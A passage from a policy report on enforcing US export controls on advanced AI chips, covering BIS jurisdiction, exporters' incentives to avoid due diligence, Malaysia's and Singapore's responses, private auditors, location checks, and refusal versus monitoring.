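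Avellar and Grunewald quote official US guidance that "the law follows the goods". An H100 could therefore travel from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Indonesia and remain subject to the EAR throughout.

China's foreign ministry calls the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The complaint has some merit, since a Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to rent out machines that it owns in its own country. But the company also wants to buy more American chips, and will probably care more about that than about jurisdiction.

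Legal authority does not guarantee that enforcement is possible. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company by itself, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and, usually, another country to extradite the suspect. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracking chips that pass through a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation from its government, because investigators need the company's records and perhaps access to its buildings.

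### American companies at home and abroad

A US exporter is the easiest party to enforce against. BIS can demand its records, fine it or take away its right to export, and prosecutors can charge its managers. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. At $30,000 each, the 1,000 H100s are worth $30 million, so the exporter could be fined up to $60 million for selling them illegally. Enforcement is most likely to fail for lack of proof, because the government may have to show what the exporter knew about a buyer that was lying to it.

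An American cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia is almost as easy to enforce against, since its headquarters, bank accounts and senior managers are in the United States. BIS also receives regular reports on chips that such companies get under the exemption from the five-country licence requirement. The weak point is that the duty itself is unclear, because a company that rents 400 H100s to each of three Chinese customers still does not know whether to count those chips together.

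BIS can also restrict what Americans do. Avellar and Grunewald note that US persons may need a licence to provide services for training AI models if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company headquartered in a D:5 country. Because this control applies to people rather than chips, it could cover an American engineer even if the training runs on Chinese chips. It also applies to any amount of computing. But it depends on knowledge, and a provider that never looks at its customers' work will rarely know what that work supports.

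### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose the exporter expects to make $3 million on the 1,000 H100s, and there is a 10 percent chance that the buyer plans to divert them to China. An investigation would cost $50,000 and reveal any such plan, after which the exporter would have to give up the sale. The expected cost of looking is:

$50,000 + 0.1 × $3 million = $350,000

If the exporter doesn't look, it risks a $60 million fine. Assume that investigators discover 10 percent of diversions and can prove the exporter's knowledge in 20 percent of the cases they discover. The expected cost of not looking is then:

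0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $60 million = $120,000

An exporter that cared only about money would not pay for an investigation. The ban on self-blinding is meant to change this by letting investigators treat deliberate avoidance as evidence of knowledge. If the ban raised the chance of proof from 20 to 80 percent, the expected cost of not investigating would rise to $480,000, making the exporter's investigation worth paying for.

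These figures are invented, but they show why the ban depends on evidence of avoidance. An email telling sales staff not to ask about end users is good evidence. A company that fills in every form but never asks an awkward question is much harder to catch. The November rule helps by requiring "robust due diligence", which may let BIS punish a company for skipping a check without proving what the check would have found, though the meaning of "robust" is still open to dispute.

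Voluntary monitoring makes the problem worse. If location software shows that 25 servers have stopped replying, the exporter has to explain a red flag that a competitor without the software would not have seen. Honest companies therefore take on a legal risk by looking more closely. Compulsory checks would remove that disadvantage, and lower penalties for companies that promptly report what they find would reduce it.

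A public blacklist makes it easier to prove what an exporter knew. Before BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, a server builder could have claimed it knew of no problem, especially since Nvidia may not have told builders about its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. After the listing, any exporter that screens its customers would have seen the name.

### Malaysia's response

BIS needs the Malaysian government for inspections, records and arrests in Malaysia. Before the November rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani was already considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Applicants would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many AI chips it will bring in. These disclosures would create, under Malaysian law, much of the registry that other proposals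 need.

Malaysia already had export controls on American AI chips, introduced in 2025, but they deal only with moving the chips. Johari was asked on 12 November about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. A company that rented computing power to Alibaba might therefore concern US officials without breaking any Malaysian law that Johari could identify.

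Two days after BIS announced its rule, Johari told operators to comply with it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia was already investigating Speedmatrix. But Johari said the government had received no evidence of illegal reexports and wanted names and shipping manifests before acting: "We cannot simply accuse." The next day, a deputy minister promised a review of chip shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

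Operators also needed to know what the rule required. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the government asked US officials about licensing and about services to third parties. It planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once it had the official requirements. Asking first was sensible, but the countdown to the deadline for existing services had already begun.

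Malaysia acted faster once BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. On 24 November, the ministry said that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This could isolate a company much faster than a court case, but it is only advice and doesn't cover a new company that the same owners might set up.

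BIS listed PT Megaspeed International, an Indonesian subsidiary, under Malaysia, but the ministry said its records showed no such company operating there. Screening software may still catch the name, but an investigator who asks the wrong government for records will lose time.

Malaysia has good economic reasons to cooperate. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about 123.5 billion ringgit. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Financing had slowed even before the rule. Bankers said about half of all deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

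Operators with no connection to smuggling can also suffer such losses. A lender that cannot tell a risky project from a safe one may reject both, whereas BIS would at least have to decide on each licence application.

### Singapore, Brazil and the threat to host countries

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help US officials carry out checks (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The government had also said that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

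It had already helped with such a check in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods, documents and compliance with the declared end use at Megaspeed. BIS blacklisted the company 17 months later. A careful investigation may have needed that long, but an inspection does little to limit harm if a suspect can keep buying chips for more than a year afterwards.

Singapore can also help with only a small part of the trade that goes through its companies. Tham cites figures for 2025 in which Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1 percent of the chips' use. Most of the chips never entered the country, so an inspector in Singapore can examine the buyer's contracts, but someone elsewhere has to find the machines.

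BIS threatens to punish countries that tolerate evasion, along with the foreign companies and individuals involved. It could add those companies and individuals to the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. Import restrictions could hurt a country far more than a fine on one data center, so the threat gives host governments a reason to take evasion seriously.

It may also discourage them from looking. A government that uncovers a large smuggling network on its territory gives Washington proof that the network was operating there. Unless BIS makes clear that it will treat such discoveries as cooperation, a cautious minister might prefer not to find the network, much as an exporter might prefer not to learn about a buyer's tenant.

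The BIS rule does not explain why Brazil is on the list, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The article suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém connected with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If so, Brazil could offer closer supervision of that site, but without an explanation it can only guess what would satisfy BIS.

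### A tenant that BIS cannot easily punish

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia may own nothing there that BIS can seize. The November rule therefore makes the exporter and the data center responsible for the licence. BIS can blacklist the tenant, as it did with Alibaba's Apex, and a provider can end the tenant's access within minutes. These steps can prevent further use, but they cannot undo the training of a model that the tenant has already copied to China.

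If a tenant falsely denied having a Chinese parent, the provider might be able to sue it for breach of contract, but that would be slow, and the tenant might be a shell company with no money. The contract could instead let the provider keep a large deposit if the tenant had lied. This would be a more useful penalty because the provider would already have the money. Apex's refundable deposits were in the billions of dollars, so large deposits are evidently possible.

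China could also discourage compliance. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States kept the restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not name targets. If China retaliated against foreign operators that turned away Chinese tenants, an operator with business in both countries would face a penalty whether it accepted or refused them.

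Promises from a buyer inside China, such as the promise to screen remote users of licensed H200s, are even harder to enforce. Tang and Tran describe US leverage over chips and users in China as "inherently limited". BIS can refuse the next licence, but that matters less if the buyer already has enough chips or the Chinese government wants it to switch to domestic ones.

### What BIS can inspect

Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's enforcement difficulties largely on a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but that money would also have to pay for licensing and for controls on many products besides AI chips. Congress decides how much of the request BIS gets.

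BIS could not inspect everyone who has advanced AI chips. Suppose it could carry out 1,500 inspections a year and devoted all of them to these chips. If the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced chips sat in groups of 1,000, an inspector would reach each group about once every 13 years. The actual interval would be shorter, since many of the chips are in the United States and large data centers hold far more than 1,000.

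Inspecting a few countries closely is much more realistic. Malaysia has 55 operating data centers, according to Tan's report. Inspecting each one four times a year would take 220 visits. At an assumed $20,000 per visit, that would cost $4.4 million, or about 1 percent of the requested budget. Finding trained inspectors and getting permission to enter may be harder than finding the money, particularly when one building contains several companies' machines.

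Cheap location checks could help BIS decide where to send inspectors. Experts in a working group that Tang and Tran consulted saw this as the checks' main value, because even a rough check can flag chips that stop responding or turn up in an unexpected country. Tang and Tran also ask whether US intelligence agencies are now better placed than anyone else to make enforcement credible. An agency might learn about a secret site that no inspector would find, but its evidence may be hard to use if giving a court or a foreign minister the documents they need would expose its source.

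### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the checking. Grunewald and Onni Aarne developed the idea in an earlier IAPS report, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. It could work as follows:

1. BIS approves auditors and publishes a standard form for their reports.
2. An auditor inspects the machines or reviews the exporter's customer checks, then uploads a report to a BIS system.
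3. Software compares the report with licences and shipping records, looking for missing customers and mismatched sites.
4. BIS staff review the high-risk cases, decide whether to investigate and impose any penalty.

Auditors with local staff could examine more sites than BIS could alone, and might understand a Malaysian corporate register better than an official in Washington would. They would still need permission to enter buildings and see records, which an exporter could require the buyer to grant in the sales contract.

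Auditors have a conflict of interest if exporters choose and pay them. An auditor that reports a problem may cost its client a $30 million sale and lose the client. A competing auditor might attract business by asking fewer questions. Financial auditors have the same conflict. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company.

BIS could reduce auditors' conflict of interest by assigning them itself, paying them from a fee on all exporters, and repeating some audits without warning. If an auditor wrongly approved 20 sites in a year and BIS randomly repeated 5 percent of all audits, the chance of catching at least one bad approval would be about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the second audit found the problem. Repeating 10 percent would raise it to about 88 percent. The risk of losing its accreditation would give an auditor much more reason to be careful.

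None of this would catch a company that failed to report a customer. Comparing the reports with BIS's own records could, but that works less well for chips that have been resold several times.

### Chips made in China

Monitoring tied to American chips does not cover computing on Chinese ones. A Huawei chip in a Chinese data center will not report to Nvidia's location software, and BIS cannot send an inspector to look at it. This is true even if the chip was made with American equipment, which could in principle bring it under the foreign direct product rule.

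How much this matters depends on how well Chinese chips can replace American ones. In February 2026, Tang and Tran wrote that the H200 was still generally better than Huawei's Ascend chips in software, in connecting large numbers of chips and in performance per watt. The gap was smaller when developers closely adapted their programs to the Chinese hardware.

The supply of Chinese-made chips was also limited. The estimate that Tang and Tran cite implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 comparable chips in 2026. Moonshot reportedly feared losing access to chips overseas, which suggests that domestic supply was still not enough for a leading developer in November.

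But fewer than 500,000 chips still provide a lot of computing power. If 400,000 of them matched the H200's peak speed and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for 50 training runs at the old US threshold of 10²⁶. Weaker software would lower the figure, but a high-priority military project could still get the chips first. Avellar and Grunewald caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. American controls can therefore slow Chinese AI development overall and make it more expensive, but they are much less able to deny computing power to one laboratory that the Chinese government favours.

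Stricter monitoring may also encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. Tang and Tran argue that each new condition gives China another reason to rely on its own chips, which reduces American leverage. China had reportedly already told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and had made some import approvals depend on purchases of domestic chips. At least inside China, then, American monitoring probably causes less substitution than Chinese industrial policy does. In Malaysia or Brazil, where buyers have more choice, burdensome monitoring could matter more.

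### Refusing, setting conditions or monitoring

For the Malaysian company's order of 1,000 H100s, BIS could refuse the sale, allow it with continuing duties, or allow it with both continuing duties and technical monitoring. The table covers five years. The cost of duties is based on one $50,000 investigation at the start and a $50,000 audit twice a year. The cost of monitoring is based on the highest estimate for a location network shared by a million chips.

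| | Refuse the sale | Continuing duties | Technical monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Stops this purchase, but not smuggling or rentals elsewhere | Customers and total computing sold, if records are honest | Location of running chips, and perhaps the type of work |
| Cost | $30 million in lost sales | $550,000 | $62,500 for location checks, plus follow-up |
| Main burden | Lawful users get no chips | Operators and customers disclose identities and usage | Owners accept outside checks and some risk to trade secrets |

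Refusal is the easiest policy to administer because BIS does not have to supervise the buyer afterwards, though it still has to stop the buyer from getting the chips through someone else. In this example, a refusal also costs the seller more than fifty times as much as the duties do, and the hospital or weather firm that wanted to rent the chips goes without them.

Continuing duties would add just under 2 percent to the price. They cover a change of tenant that a location check would miss, but they depend on an operator that keeps honest records and a host government that will help if the operator doesn't. Malaysia and Singapore have at least offered some of that help.

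Location checks cost so little that there is little reason to leave them out. Workload classification would be a bad condition to attach to every sale, because checking the false alarms could take too much labor. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might raise roughly 87,000 false alarms a day at 1,000 chips. Spending one minute on each would take 1,450 hours, or the full working day of about 180 people. Inspectors could still use such a classifier when they already suspected a particular customer.

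For the Malaysian order, continuing duties combined with location checks seem better than refusal or constant inspection of the work. The same measures would be much less dependable for H200s going to China, where BIS can do little if the buyer breaks its promises. BIS would be wise to approve only as many chips for China as it could accept in the hands of any Chinese user, including the military.
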